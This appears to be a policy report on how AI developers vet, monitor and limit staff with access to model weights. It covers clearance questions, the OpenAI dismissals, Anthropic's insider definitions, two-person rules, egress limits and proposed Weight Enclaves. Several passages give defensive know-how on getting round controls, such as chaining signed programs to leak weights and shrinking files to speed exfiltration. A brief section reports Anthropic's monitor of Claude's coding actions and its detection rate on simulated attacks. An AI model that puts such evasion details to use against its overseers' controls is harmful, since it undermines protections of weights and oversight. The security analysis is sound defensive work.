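The government has repeatedly narrowed the mental-health question on its security clearance form. DCoE's *Worried about Security Question 21* explains that the form used to ask whether applicants had consulted a health professional about an emotional or mental-health condition in the past seven years. Some counselling was exempt, such as for grief or combat stress, but someone who had seen a therapist for mild anxiety had to say so.

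A revision announced in November 2016 replaced this with questions about more serious matters. People now report a court finding of mental incompetence, court-ordered treatment, a hospital stay, certain diagnoses that may impair judgement, or a condition they think could affect their reliability. ClearanceJobs' *national security leaders work to destigmatize mental health* (2022) describes the aim as letting service members get treatment without worrying about their clearance.

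Some of these questions began with "Have you ever" and so had no time limit. The Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, introduced in November 2023, asks only about hospital stays and treatment in the past five years.

Nobody seems to have measured whether either revision led more people to seek care. Nearly half of applicants were still worried in the Leidos survey, which appears to date from about 2022, some years after the first revision. Rumours about the old rule may have persisted after it changed. Walsh and colleagues felt it necessary to tell applicants that anyone who advises them to avoid mental-health treatment is wrong.

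### When a report costs more than silence

A private employer generally cannot ask its staff about depression anyway, but the same fear applies to debts, threats and foreign approaches. Suppose an employee has a problem and is deciding whether to tell the security office. She will report it, if she thinks only of her own interests, when

*R* − *H* < *qC*

where *R* is what reporting would cost her, *H* is the value of any help she would get, *q* is the chance that the company finds out anyway, and *C* is what she would lose if it discovered that she had hidden the problem.

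The engineer with gambling debts might rate the harm of losing her job at 100. If she believes there is a 40% chance that the company will find out, and that it would then dismiss her, *qC* is 40. If she expects reporting the debt to lead to a paid suspension of her access, she might rate that harm at 20, so she reports it. But if a colleague reported a similar debt last year and the company dismissed him, she will put *R* at 100 and keep quiet unless she expects a great deal of help.

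Harsher penalties for hiding things can make people report debts, which lenders will probably record sooner or later. They have much less effect on secrets that leave no record. If a stranger at a conference threatens an engineer's parents abroad, the chance that the company finds out may be 2%, which makes *qC* only 2. The engineer will report the threat only if he expects the help to be worth about as much as the trouble. For these cases, an employer has to make reporting less trouble (lower *R*) or the help more valuable (raise *H*).

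The numbers above are invented, but a US Army study suggests that the effect is large. Warner and colleagues (2011) compared soldiers' answers in the routine post-deployment health screening, which carried their names, with answers to an anonymous survey in the same brigade. Depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common in the anonymous answers. About a fifth of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress said they were not comfortable answering the routine screening honestly.

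If an employer punishes disclosure, its security office will receive fewer reports and may wrongly conclude that staff have fewer problems. The employer would also lose a major source of information. When the US government already knows about a problem before an alert arrives, it usually knows from an earlier report.

A company can promise not to fire anyone or cut their pay merely for honestly reporting a debt or an approach from an outsider. It still can't promise that a report will have no consequences. It may have to temporarily suspend an indebted engineer's access, and it could hardly overlook her admission that she had already copied the model weights. Staff will judge the company's promise by how it treats the first person who relies on it.

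### Scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics were about paperwork, such as grant applications that left out ties to Chinese institutions. Police arrested Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 on charges of this kind. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the funding agency had not required him to disclose those ties.

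Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of the respondents, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

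Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now intended to avoid applying for them. Their most common reason was fear of legal trouble over a mistake on a disclosure form. An employer creates the same problem by punishing honest reports, although these scientists could avoid the form by not applying for a grant.

The survey has weaknesses. It recruited respondents partly through an advocacy group for Asian American scholars, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also blamed anti-Asian violence, which had risen during the pandemic. No equivalent survey exists from before 2018. The researchers also found, from the affiliations on more than two million papers, that a growing number of scientists of Chinese origin were leaving the United States for China. But this trend had begun before the initiative, and China was offering them good posts.

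Linwei Ding's conviction shows that the threat of theft is real. That justifies investigating theft, but not treating shared ancestry as a warning sign. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, its national security chief said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department viewed people with ties to China differently. An AI developer that called in only its Chinese-born staff to discuss their foreign contacts would risk causing the same fear and facing a discrimination claim.

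### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak of confidential data (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the information went to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

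OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The article says the dismissals came after the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

The two accounts could both be true. The researchers may have broken a clear rule because they thought the company was hiding a danger, and the company may have enforced the rule more eagerly because the researchers were critics. An employer needs to be able to act when staff pass on confidential material. If researchers could decide which outsiders deserved to see such material, a foreign agent posing as a safety group could easily obtain it. But some confidential material is embarrassing rather than dangerous,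 and safety researchers are the people most likely to come across it.

A company can use the tools that trace leaks to identify dissenters too. File logs show who opened a document, stored messages show who discussed it, and breaking the confidentiality policy is grounds for dismissal. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, 20 of them have criticised its leaders, and 30% of both critics and non-critics have broken some rule on handling documents in the past year. If the company searches everyone's files, it will find 60 offenders, six of them critics. If a manager asks security to search only the critics, it will find only those six. If the company then dismisses them, it will have used its security rules to remove critics, even though every finding was true.

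An outsider judging the OpenAI case would therefore want to know not only whether the three broke a policy, but also what prompted the investigation, whether that happened before or after the researchers complained, and how the company had treated other staff who shared similar material. The material itself also matters, since test results that worry a researcher are very different from details of how the company protects its weights. Most of this is unclear from the public accounts, so they don't establish whether OpenAI was punishing dissent.

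A researcher who hears about the case may become more careful with documents, which is what the company wants, or she may stop raising concerns. California's whistleblower laws protect some reports to officials and colleagues, but they may not cover giving documents to a private safety group. If she sees no safe way to take a concern further, the company could lose an important source of warnings about its own models.

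### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Critics and supporters of monitoring often propose similar safeguards, most commonly confidential support from someone outside the security office, such as the counsellor the indebted engineer might see. Many US employers already offer counselling through employee assistance programmes, but Defense One (2022) reported that only 3.5% of employees use them each year, and stigma may be one reason. No published trial seems to have tested whether separating support from security leads more people with sensitive access to come forward.

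US pilots have had a similar arrangement since 1976. They can report safety mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, even though over half of the pilots surveyed had avoided health care for fear of losing their certificates. This suggests that people will disclose a great deal when the body receiving the report cannot punish them. But NASA needs only the lesson, whereas an AI developer may need to know whose access to suspend. Its counsellor therefore could not keep everything private, and would have to report a theft in progress, for example.

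Some indirect evidence supports written limits on how a company may use monitoring data. For example, a policy might say that the company will use logs from weight servers only to investigate security incidents, and never to rate anyone's performance or find out who contacted a regulator. The meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where employers were open about monitoring, but it did not test whether people reported more problems or stole less. However, Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a study in which job candidates thought less of companies with heavy monitoring, even when given the usual justifications. A company with a strict regime will therefore probably have to reduce monitoring rather than explain it better.

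An independent appeal would help most in a dispute like OpenAI's, if the reviewer could see what triggered the investigation and how the company had treated similar cases. US clearance holders have a right to appeal. If they lose, they can ask for reconsideration after a year, but DCSA requires them to document that the problem has been resolved and may still refuse. These procedures have existed for decades, but no one has shown whether they make clearance holders more willing to report problems. Thiel found that fair treatment softens people's reaction to monitoring, which is a reason to expect some benefit from an independent appeal, though probably not from an appeal to the manager who ordered the search.

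Publishing statistics, as DCSA does on mental health, is the cheapest safeguard. RAND's *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* attributes much of the confusion about vetting to official information that is unclear and hard to find. Plain figures ought therefore to help, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison to test this.

A small company would struggle to copy this. If ten people have reported problems and none has lost their job, the risk of dismissal could still be as high as 26%, because at that risk there is a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that none of the ten would be dismissed. With so few cases, colleagues might also guess who the ten were. Several developers could pool their numbers, or a company could let a trusted outsider inspect its cases and say publicly whether the company had kept its promises.

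## What AI developers say they do after hiring

None of the five leading developers considered here (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) appears to have announced that it rechecks the lives of existing staff. They may do more than they admit, since details of their checks could help a spy evade them. Their public statements, and press reports about them, cover the following:

| Company | Checks at hiring | Later checks on a person's life | Activity monitoring |
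|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strict vetting, without details | None announced | Monitors servers and staff devices, partly to catch malicious insiders |
| OpenAI | None described | None announced | Recruits investigators who search logs and access records |
| Google DeepMind | None described | None announced | None described, though its parent company, Google, detected Linwei Ding's uploads |
| Meta | None described | None announced | None described |
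| xAI | None described | None announced | None described |

The claim of strict vetting comes from a statement Anthropic gave the Financial Times, which Constantin summarised. Strict vetting could mean one thorough background check before someone's first day or a fresh review every year. Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing doesn't settle which. The company warned investors there about false identities and outside pressure on staff, but it could give these warnings without describing its defences.

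The public information about Meta concerns physical access. According to Constantin, its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Restricting entry reduces the number of people Meta has to trust, but it is not a way of reassessing those who work inside.

### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic has published the most about insiders, mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company divided insiders by their access:

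- **Basic insider risk** comes from someone who has no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from someone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders does not depend on skill. An accountant who is a brilliant hacker is a basic insider. A new engineer who can ask for an hour on a weight server and the engineer with gambling debts are both sophisticated insiders.

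Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is the set of protections it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, but in 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic therefore no longer committed to being highly protected against the people with the most direct access to the weights, although it still had controls on their access.

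Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (prompting that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It said that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable about probability but weaker about harm, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

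Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gave another reason, which was that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The first explanation implies that Anthropic did not need this protection, while the second implies that it could not yet provide it. Both may be true, but the second is more worrying.

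### The policy now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The company no longer lists specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. It now presents its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. It calls this "eyes on everything". The plan is part of the company's preparations for models that can take over most AI research, so it may not describe what happens today.

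The industry recommendations go further and call for a developer of such models to be able to argue convincingly that even malicious staff with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But it says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations unilaterally, so this statement is not a promise to impose controls on its own CEO.

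Version 3.4 contains nothing about background checks before or after hiring. It mentions "regular-clearance" staff, which shows that Anthropic has internal clearance levels. The company had planned these by October 2024, according to a non-binding list of security measures still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). A higher government clearance involves a deeper investigation of the person, but a higher level at Anthropic may only give permission to read more documents. An obvious time to recheck staff would be when they move up a level, but the company has not said whether it does this.

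The same 2024 list included an insider threat programme to encourage staff to report risks. This is the closest Anthropic has come to describing self-reporting, but it is unclear whether employees would report their own debts or only a colleague's odd behaviour.

### What Anthropic counts for AI but not for people

The February *Risk Report* describes how Anthropic monitors actions on its servers and staff devices with tools designed to catch outside hackers and malicious insiders. The report's appendix on protecting weights lists ten notable controls, including approval by a second employee before anyone gets access. None of the ten involves checking on a person's private life.

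The company does not say how many employees its insider monitoring flags, but it gives much more detail about a separate system that checks its own AI, Claude, for bad behaviour when staff use it to write code. For over 90% of employees, this monitor runs on at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands. It flags roughly 10,000 items a week. Software removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks.

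A detection rate for human spies would be much harder to produce, because a company cannot generate 187 realistic examples of spying by staff. But Anthropic could publish the other numbers for people too: how many it covers, how many alerts arise and how many of those a human reads.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic's customers use its models partly through data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this broke the policy then in force. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, but a cloud company's executives could in theory order their staff to copy the model weights from the company's machines.

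Anthropic employees replied that the policy did not cover this threat. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, so on his reading it also excluded a cloud executive. He also doubted that the threat was realistic. Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way, and estimated that this reading expanded the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and that most of the group worked at Anthropic.

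The word's meaning still matters for rechecking insiders. If a cloud provider's administrators can access the model weights, a yearly check of Anthropic's own employees would miss them, so Anthropic would have to rely on the provider's vetting or require checks in the contract. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text in the next version, but version 3.4 has no definition that settles the question.

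### Warnings inside OpenAI

Much of what is known about OpenAI comes from people who have complained about it. In November 2026, Reuters published an account from five people familiar with the company, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said staff had raised concerns about operational security with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

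Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read technical details of projects they did not work on. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Research notes were also spread across GitHub and Slack.

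OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". According to one source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

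These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the warnings go back years and OpenAI was describing its current position. But the sudden transfer of that many engineers suggests the company thought it had a lot to fix.

Huxiu's Chinese-language article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) recounts that a hacker broke into an OpenAI staff forum in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking information, a decision he considers political.

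None of these critics is reported to have discussed whether OpenAI rechecks its staff, though their complaint is relevant to how many people it would have to recheck. It is also unclear whether any rule required Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder, to disclose his regular contact with a Saudi royal. Reuters reported that the royal was trying to recruit him for an AI venture.

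### Investigators from the FBI and CIA

OpenAI and Anthropic are both recruiting people to investigate insiders. Huxiu reports that the job-data firm Revelio Labs counted 22 such posts at OpenAI in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and 33 at Anthropic, up from 14. These appear to be vacancies rather than filled jobs, and a former Secret Service agent says both companies struggle to fill them. Both companies have also grown quickly, which probably explains part of the increase.

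OpenAI has also raised its requirements for internal risk investigators. In early 2024 it wanted at least three years' experience and offered up to $275,000. It recently advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, with base pay of up to $500,000. The government will continuously vet these investigators if they keep their clearances active, but the engineers they investigate may never be checked again.

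The work described in the notices mostly starts with a technical alert or a suspicion. OpenAI's investigator follows a case for months, using logs, digital forensics, public information and interviews. Anthropic's investigator also examines outside threats to employees and conducts "sensitive interviews". This work could be useful when a routine recheck finds something, but Huxiu's descriptions of the posts do not mention routine rechecks.

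An investigation can still intrude deeply into an employee's private life. Huxiu cites reports that OpenAI's security team searched the personal phones of the three safety researchers the company later dismissed, and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three deny leaking. It is unclear whether they consented to the search.

Senior appointments show that the companies take espionage seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, advises it on national security. These people know government vetting from careers spent under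 it, but a private employer cannot copy much of it. Their appointments are therefore weak evidence of how the companies check engineers years after hiring them.

### Five facts that would allow a comparison

Suppose two developers both announce strict vetting. One searches the criminal records of 40 engineers every five years. The other checks 400 people every year, including their debts and outside jobs, and lets them appeal. Nobody outside could tell the two apart. To make a comparison possible, each company would have to publish:

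1. **Who it rechecks.** This means the permissions that put someone in the programme, the number of people, and whether it includes contractors, cloud staff and executives. A former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML told Huxiu's sources that 90% of companies ignore the risk of spies compromising their executives.
2. **What it checks.** The company would list its sources, such as court records, credit reports or questions about outside jobs.
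3. **How often it checks**, which events prompt an earlier review, and how long an alert usually waits.
4. **What standard it applies**, who decides, and how an employee can appeal.
5. **What happened.** The company would give the number of people it checked, flagged, suspended and restored to access.

A company could publish the first four without helping a spy much. The US government publishes its 13 guidelines for clearance decisions, and a company could say that it checks people yearly without revealing the date. The fifth is harder for a small team to publish, so the team might need an outside reviewer to inspect its cases instead.

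Anthropic could put this information in its Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, describes the reports as valuable but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic has begun to arrange outside reviews, in which reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly, though its policy requires one only in certain circumstances. It has also promised to follow the safety measures it describes in a Risk Report or to disclose noteworthy changes. If it described a yearly recheck there, dropping the practice without disclosing it would break that promise.

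## Designing access so that less depends on trusting individuals

Any method of checking people will miss some who have become a risk. An AI developer can prepare for this by limiting what one person can do alone. If the engineer with gambling debts cannot copy or alter model weights by herself, the company loses much less when it fails to notice her debts. Limiting access also leaves the company with fewer people to check closely, because an employee who can only send questions to a model poses little more danger to the weights than a customer does.

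### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest step is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. RAND recommends storing weights only on servers, in a few closely monitored systems. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who led the writing of the draft SL5 standard, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes kept weights on laptops as recently as May 2025. One forgotten copy on a laptop can defeat every other protection, because a thief will look for the easiest copy to take.

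Halving the number of people with access roughly halves the chance that one of them has turned against the company. But those who keep access can do as much harm as before, and anyone trying to recruit an insider has a shorter list of people to approach.

Since many engineers need the weights only occasionally, a company can grant access for a task and withdraw it when the task ends. If 60 engineers each need direct access for two weeks a year, only two or three of them have it on an average day. For most of the year, a thief who steals an engineer's password can't use it to get direct access to the weights. Temporary access does less to stop a patient insider, who can wait for the next project or invent a reason to request access.

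### Working with weights without copying them

RAND pointed out that most work on a model does not require reading the whole weight file. An engineer can send a fine-tuning job to a server, where software reads the weights and returns test results. RAND argues that such interfaces ease the dispute over whether to restrict access to a few dozen people, because many employees can still work with the model even if only a few can copy it.

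An interface still has weak points. The people who maintain it could add a way to copy the weights. Users could collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is why RAND suggests limiting how many requests each account can make. Users could also submit a job that damages the model. If they can run their own programs behind the interface, a program that reads the weights for training could also save a copy elsewhere.

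Signed code is meant to stop staff from running code that hasn't been approved. Reviewers test a program and attach a cryptographic signature, and the machines run only programs with a valid one. Thiergart and colleagues would require this for all software on machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. They would also ban interactive coding on those machines, so a researcher could no longer type a command, look at the result and try another.

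Reviewers can miss hidden flaws, and whoever controls the signing keys can approve anything. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of attacks that combine operations that are harmless on their own. One approved program might read a small part of the weights to check for errors, and another might send error reports to an outside system. Running the two in the right order thousands of times could leak all the weights.

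A company can easily encrypt model weights on a disk, but ordinary machines decrypt them into memory to run the model, and an administrator of the machine may be able to read them there. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

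In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in hardware security. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend partly on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer cannot fix these gaps quickly by itself. Even perfect hardware would run a harmful program if it carried a valid signature.

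### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weight files are far larger than almost anything else staff need to send out of a secure system, so a company can make them slow to copy out by limiting how fast data may leave. If the file holds *S* bytes and the limit is *b* bytes a second, copying it out takes *S*/*b* seconds.

At one megabyte a second, a stolen one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy out, which gives a security team some time to notice. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take about three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

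The real time could be shorter or longer:

- A thief could store each number less precisely and shrink the file to a quarter of its size, at some cost in quality. The three years would become about nine and a half months.
- If the building has ten separate connections, each with its own ten-kilobyte limit, a thief who used them all would need less than four months.
- If ordinary work already takes up 90% of the allowance, the thief has only the remaining tenth, and the theft takes ten times as long.

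A low limit is much harder to apply to machines that serve customers. Suppose a company's customers together receive a million words a second. At about six bytes a word, that is six megabytes a second, so a terabyte could leave in two days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, but acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output.

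RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind, since a research server needs to send out far less data than one running a popular chatbot.

A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from altering the weights or carrying them out on a disk or even a one-terabyte memory card smaller than a postage stamp.

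### When two people must agree

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action, such as copying weights to a new server. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone.

Suppose a company has 50 custodians, meaning people who can authorise such actions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised. If *n* is the number of custodians and *p* is the chance for each, then

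P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With 50 custodians, the chance of at least one compromised person is about 5%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.12%. A thief who needs two compromised custodians is therefore about 40 times less likely to have them. Cutting the number of custodians helps even more when the company also has a two-person rule, because the number of possible pairs falls faster than the number of people:

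| Custodians | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented. The calculation also assumes that one person's betrayal doesn't make another's more likely, which is often false. The Navy spy John Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the spies in Herbig's study. If a compromised custodian has even a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance that at least two of the 50 are compromised rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

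Requiring a second person's approval can fail even without collusion, because the second person may defer to the first. Suppose the head of research asks a junior engineer to approve an urgent request late at night. The engineer may approve it because he assumes his boss has a good reason, or because he worries that asking for one would hurt his career, in which case a spy needs to recruit only the head of research.

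Requiring approval gives less protection when approvers are careless. An approver who handles 30 routine requests a week may stop reading them. If approvers let one request in five through unread, an insider who makes ten improper requests has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one approved, unless an approver reads one and reports it first.

Even a careful approver can judge only the request. The indebted engineer's job requires access to the weights, so her request would look normal. To catch her making an extra copy, a second person would have to watch what she did once she had access and understand it.

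Companies can reduce the risks of collusion and deference by changing how they choose approvers. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. If software picks the approver at random from the other 49 custodians, a corrupt custodian with one accomplice has a 1 in 49 chance of getting that person. He could cancel the request and resubmit it until the accomplice is picked, so the company should look into abandoned requests. Choosing approvers from outside the requester's chain of command would make them less likely to defer to the requester, though they may know too little about the work to spot a bad request.

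The rule can also delay an urgent repair if nobody is available to approve it. If a company lets one person act alone in an emergency, an insider has a reason to cause an emergency, so the company should at least have someone else review every emergency action soon afterwards.

### Anthropic's controls and the proposed Weight Enclaves

Some of these measures already exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires signatures on changes to the code behind its security systems, and its devices run only software from an approved list.

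Anthropic has begun to limit outbound data from the systems that hold its model weights. It calls these limits "preliminary" and hopes eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits has already helped Anthropic detect suspicious transfers, because it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

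The most ambitious proposal is the Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard of March 2026. It is a group of machines in one building that holds the weights and runs every task that needs to read them directly. The enclave sits inside a larger private network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers and AI systems can try out unreviewed code in confined parts of that network, but only tested and signed programs can enter the enclave.

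| | What Anthropic reported in May 2025 | What the draft SL5 standard proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | A second person approves each request for access to weights | Two people authorise operations on weights, and two must be present in the secured rooms |
| Signed code | Signatures on changes to important code | Machines with weights run only tested and signed programs |
| Outbound data | Preliminary limits | A hardware limit that makes theft too slow to be practical |
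| Outside connections | Cutting weights off from outside networks may eventually be necessary | None |

The draft does not specify how low the data limit should be. Anything too large for the limit would have to leave on encrypted disks, which the company would then have to guard. Two enclaves could not have a direct network connection, so training one model across several sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that carrying updates between sites on disks once a day could solve this.

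The draft's goal is for companies to be able to reach this standard by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but that does not commit either company to building an enclave. The draft also sorts staff into tiers with different levels of vetting, so technical controls are evidently not meant to replace checks on people.

Recent assessments suggest that AI companies' security still needs much improvement. RAND rates security on a scale of one to five, and a company at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that both companies were at or just below level three. If so, even an insider without a foreign government's backing might get past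 their security. A few days before that report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights.

### The people who run the controls

Somebody has to set the data limit, hold the signing keys and decide who counts as a custodian. An administrator who can add a false name to the list of approvers can approve his own request, and one who can raise the limit for an hour can make the 12-day calculation irrelevant.

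A company can require two people to approve any change to its controls, and divide the work so that the person who manages approvals cannot also delete the logs. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at security level 3 and four at level 4, so that defeating one layer does not expose the weights. These steps reduce the number of people the company has to trust completely, but probably not to zero. The company should give high priority to rechecking anyone who can still change or bypass several controls, even if they never work on a model.

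The controls also slow research. A researcher who used to test an idea in ten minutes may have to wait a day for someone to review and sign her code. Testing 20 ideas one after another would then take about a month instead of an afternoon. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that the companies need an approach better suited to their work.

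Delays can weaken security too, because people under pressure ask for exceptions. When Anthropic described its new controls, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. A company that tracks which exceptions are open and who has them will know better how many people can reach its weights than one that relies on its written policy.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

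A thief may not need the weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most important insights take only a few sentences to explain. A 500-word description is about three kilobytes, so it could leave a secure network in less than half a second even if outgoing data were limited to ten kilobytes a second. An employee could also describe the idea to someone in conversation.

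The recorder found in an OpenAI conference room shows the same problem, because no control on a weight server could have protected what executives said in that room. A lock on the door might have helped. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who said after the arrest that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

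Stolen insights are harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to build a model with them. But a good technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. It can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon others discover it or find something better.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what they need for their part of the work. This is difficult in AI research, where good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. It also cannot stop people from taking what they already know to a new project or a competitor.

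Stronger protection for ideas would require more intrusion into employees' lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that resisting most operations by leading intelligence agencies would probably require a company to restrict international travel, make staff report relationships and allow remote work only from approved places. At the highest level of protection, they include living quarters on site. They do not recommend these measures for every company and leave each one to decide which insights justify them.

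Better access design can protect the weights with intrusive checks on fewer people, but it does much less to protect ideas. A developer could reasonably accept more risk with techniques that competitors will probably discover within months, and reserve its closest checks for people who can still copy the weights or change the controls around them.

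## How an AI developer could reassess staff who hold weight access

Even after a company limits access to its model weights, a few people can copy them or change the controls around them. The Sensitivity Levels framework in the draft SL5 standard is the most specific published plan for rechecking these people.

### Five levels and their intervals

Thiergart and colleagues would have a company give every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company would review these assignments every year, and sooner if a job's duties or access changed significantly. The checks get stricter as the level rises:

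| | Lowest levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | A long disclosure form, the "Private SF-86" | The same form, plus interviews with the person and their references |
| Rescreening | Every 18 months at SenL-1 | Every 13 months at SenL-5 |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring of what the person does on restricted systems |
| Signed obligations | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after they leave |

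The company would also rescreen anyone who moves to a higher level, or whose monitoring turns up a triggering event.

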